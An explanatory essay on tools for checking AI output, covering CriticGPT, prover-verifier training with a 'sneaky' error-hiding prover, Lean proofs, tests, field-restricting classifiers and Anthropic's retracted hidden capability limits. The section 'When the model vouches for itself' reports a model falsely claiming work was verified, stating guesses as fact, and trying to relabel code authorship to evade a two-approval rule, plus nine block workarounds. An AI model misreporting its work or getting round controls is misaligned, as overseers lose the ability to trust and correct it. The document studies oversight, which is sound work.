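CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. In one example, CriticGPT found a security hole in ChatGPT's solution to the folder task from Perry and colleagues' study. Most participants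 in that study had also got the task wrong.

CriticGPT invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. When reviewers edited its critiques, the resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. The reviewers helped mainly by removing false alarms, which takes some ability to check them. The trial included no novices, who might have removed real bugs from the list or changed correct code to fix invented ones.

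CriticGPT also reviewed answers that one of ChatGPT's trainers had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. About three in four of the flagged problems therefore made no substantial difference. When people rechecked answers rated flawless without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating. The 24% and 6% are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had flagged a problem.

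McAleese and colleagues could make the critic report more problems or fewer. Longer lists contained more real bugs but also more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance was best. The best balance probably depends on the user. Someone deciding whether to release a powerful AI might accept ten false alarms to catch one fatal error, if they have the skill and time to investigate all eleven reports. A novice who cannot tell real bugs from false ones would be better off with a short, reliable list.

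People with less knowledge may get less from such help. For example, AI-written suggestions for checking an answer did not improve the scores of freelancers in a study by Recchia and colleagues.

### Training models to write answers people can follow

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

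The researchers then tried a different kind of training, which repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the training examples and train a fresh verifier.

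Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged them during training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the prover had written before training, and more of them were right.

The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest a developer might avoid it by letting a model solve the problem by any method and then write a separate explanation for the reader.

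The training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but failed when it had a ten-thousandth. It also worked poorly when the two were the same size, perhaps because the prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers had the right answer to every problem, which an overseer of work beyond human ability would not have.

The same training produced a model that is good at hiding mistakes. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single wrong equation in otherwise sound work. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the errors as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. A developer could use such a model to produce realistic errors for training critics, or to mislead people with convincing wrong answers.

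Current models are trained for other goals besides being easy to follow. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning was denser than that of its earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language.

### Proofs and tests

A machine-checked proof offers much stronger assurance than a critique. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every term has an exact definition. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions, barring a fault in the kernel. This holds no matter how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether any human understands it.

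The reader still has to judge whether the formal theorem means what they think it means. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts customers' names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. A person can notice this omission without understanding the proof, but only if they think about what the theorem leaves out.

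In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the results and that Lean had checked the proofs. The main result is a faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. Lean's check established that the method works as stated, so experts did not need to verify the proof line by line. They still had to judge whether the method endangers the encryption that people use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the method does not break the current American standards.

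Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests. Tests work especially well when a program is translated from one programming language to another, because developers can run both versions on the same input and check the new version's results against the old one's. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes such a translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. One engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

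Nobody could have read that much code carefully in the time, because it would have meant reading about 100 lines a minute for eleven eight-hour days. Developers had to rely mainly on automatic checks. They can run Bun's tests on either version because the tests are largely written in TypeScript, and Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before a program runs.

Tests of this kind show that the new program behaves like the old one in the tested cases. They miss faults that both versions share and new faults in untested cases. They are also much weaker evidence if the AI that writes the code can change the tests, but a supervisor who cannot read the code can still insist that the tests stay unchanged.

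### When the model vouches for itself

Users can rely on an AI agent's statement that it has tested its work instead of checking the work themselves, but such statements aren't always true. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its staff. In 16 of them, the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. In another 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact.

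In one case, an employee asked the model to rebuild an automated revenue report. The model checked the structure of the new version but never ran it, then described it as "verified end-to-end". This false claim did little harm because the employee got an error as soon as they ran the report.

Another mistake was harder to catch. While monitoring a newly released change to a live system, the model reported no sign of errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 of another type built up under a different name. When the problem was discovered, the model underestimated its size by a factor of 20. The user found several later mistakes in the model's account by noticing that parts of it didn't make sense.

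The 16 cases are about 1.8% of the total. At that rate, a team that relied on 40 such reports would have about an even chance that at least one was false. But the true rate could be higher or lower, because Anthropic used Claude to search the records for problems, and Claude may share Mythos 5's blind spots. Anthropic was also looking for clear failings by the standard of a competent employee rather than counting every inaccurate report.

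Checking whether a test took place often takes less expertise than judging whether it was a good one. In a third case, the model reported that a new feature for storing passwords could confuse one customer's credentials with another's. The user doubted this and asked for proof, and the record of the supposed test turned out to be empty. A novice could have discovered this too by asking to see the record, but would not have been able to tell from a full record whether the test was sound.

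Some controls work even if the user notices nothing. Company rules required two people to approve code written by an AI, but only one for code written by a person. In one session, the model tried to list the user as the author so that one approval would be enough, but an automatic permission check stopped it. Anthropic found nine cases in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping, so users need controls that the model can't change.

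### The same checker for overseers and misusers

A tool that finds errors for people overseeing AI can also find them for people misusing it. McAleese and colleagues warned that models good at finding bugs could help attackers who have a program's source code, although they did not think CriticGPT was good enough to make a real difference. The same risk applies to any harmful plan that would otherwise fail because of an error its author cannot see.

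Suppose, in the step model, that an AI gets 80% of steps right on a twenty-step task, and a critic leads users to repair 60% of the errors they would otherwise leave in place. An overseer who already repairs half of the errors would go from a 12% chance of a sound result to 44%. A novice who repairs none would go from 1% to 19%. The overseer gains more percentage points, but the novice becomes about sixteen times as likely to succeed. In practice the novice would probably gain less than this, because critics raise false alarms and a novice is worse at dismissing them.

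One way to separate the two users is to restrict a tool by field. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model answers instead, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release. A general critic could be restricted the same way, reviewing a tax calculation but not a plan involving a dangerous virus.

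Such filters also catch harmless work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of ordinary programming tasks, a classifier interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and the weaker model finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the unrestricted Mythos 5. Everyday use triggered the filters less often. More than 95% of sessions had no interruption, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

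Filters can miss harmful work too. An error in arithmetic or logic looks much the same in any field, so a classifier may not recognise a request to check one isolated step from a dangerous plan. The people with the best reasons to check dangerous work, such as biosecurity researchers, also ask about the subjects filters block.

Developers can instead restrict a tool by user. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that protect important software, and planned a similar programme for biologists with beneficial projects. This lets a legitimate overseer use the full tool in a sensitive field. But vetting tends to favour large organisations, and a student or independent researcher may need the tool more because they have fewer colleagues to ask for help. Vetting also fails if someone steals the model. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state making a determined attempt would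 have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities.

Some checks require access to the inside of a model, so no filter is needed to keep them from misusers who can only send it messages. For example, Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found signs that the model represented some reckless actions as wrong while it was taking them. Work on such methods could help overseers with little benefit to misusers, at least while the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) remain private.

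### Wrong answers as a safeguard

If misusers cannot recognise errors, a developer might protect the public by giving them wrong answers on purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that this could work better than refusing. A refusal is obvious, so a determined person looks for the information elsewhere. A plausible wrong answer can make the same person more confident while they waste time on something that will not work.

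Zhang and colleagues did not test this by giving participants misleading answers. Active Site's laboratory trial offers some indirect support, because many of its novices never corrected an unworkable cloning plan. However, some of the errors may have been the novices' own.

Planted errors may not work well against the people who matter most, because trained misusers are the most likely to notice a wrong answer. Even novices could notice a problem by comparing several models, if one developer's model gave false answers and the others did not. Better critics would also make planted errors easier to find, so a developer that planted errors and also offered such critics would undermine its own safeguard.

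The method would also mislead innocent people. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from a misuser, and a classifier flags every such request but also one legitimate request in 1,000. For every misuser who received a false answer, about 100 legitimate users would receive one too. A student who gets a refusal knows to ask a teacher or consult a book, but one who gets a convincing false answer may learn it, repeat it or act on it.

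### Anthropic's undisclosed limits

Anthropic briefly used a milder version of this approach, in which the model gave weaker answers instead of false ones. Its first system card for Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026 and quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described safeguards against requests for help with building the most advanced language models. The safeguards would make the model less effective by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it, and they would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

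The measure was meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. These users were mostly experts, so the measure did not depend on them being unable to check answers. Even a developer who is very good at checking may not notice that a model has held back help, because running its code shows that the code works, but not whether the model could have written something better.

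Anthropic defended keeping its safeguards secret by arguing that people can probe a visible one, changing their request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

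Researchers objected within hours. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI". Misalignment usually means an AI pursues something other than what people want from it, and here the developer would have caused it deliberately. Lambert added that a company could go on to have a model secretly manipulate a workplace if the company considered that workplace's use of AI unsafe, though he did not accuse Anthropic of doing so.

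Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, who feared the limits would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while holding others back. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the episode supported the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

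The direct harm to most users would have been small. If 5% of answers had been poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% because of the safeguard, only about one poor answer in 170 would have been deliberate. But Anthropic expected the affected requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A researcher at one of these could not have told whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea, an ordinary model error or the hidden safeguard. This would have been a particular problem for anyone using the model to test the safety of other AI systems, because weakened help could have made the tests less reliable.

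Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company replaced the safeguard, according to the system card's changelog for 11 June. Flagged requests in its apps now go to an Opus model, and the app shows the user which model answered. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had lost.

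Openness also has drawbacks. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the new classifiers, so some legitimate researchers may have lost help that the hidden version would have given them. But they can see when this happens and use another tool or ask Anthropic to correct the mistake. The people Anthropic wants to stop can see it too, and can rephrase their requests or switch to another model.
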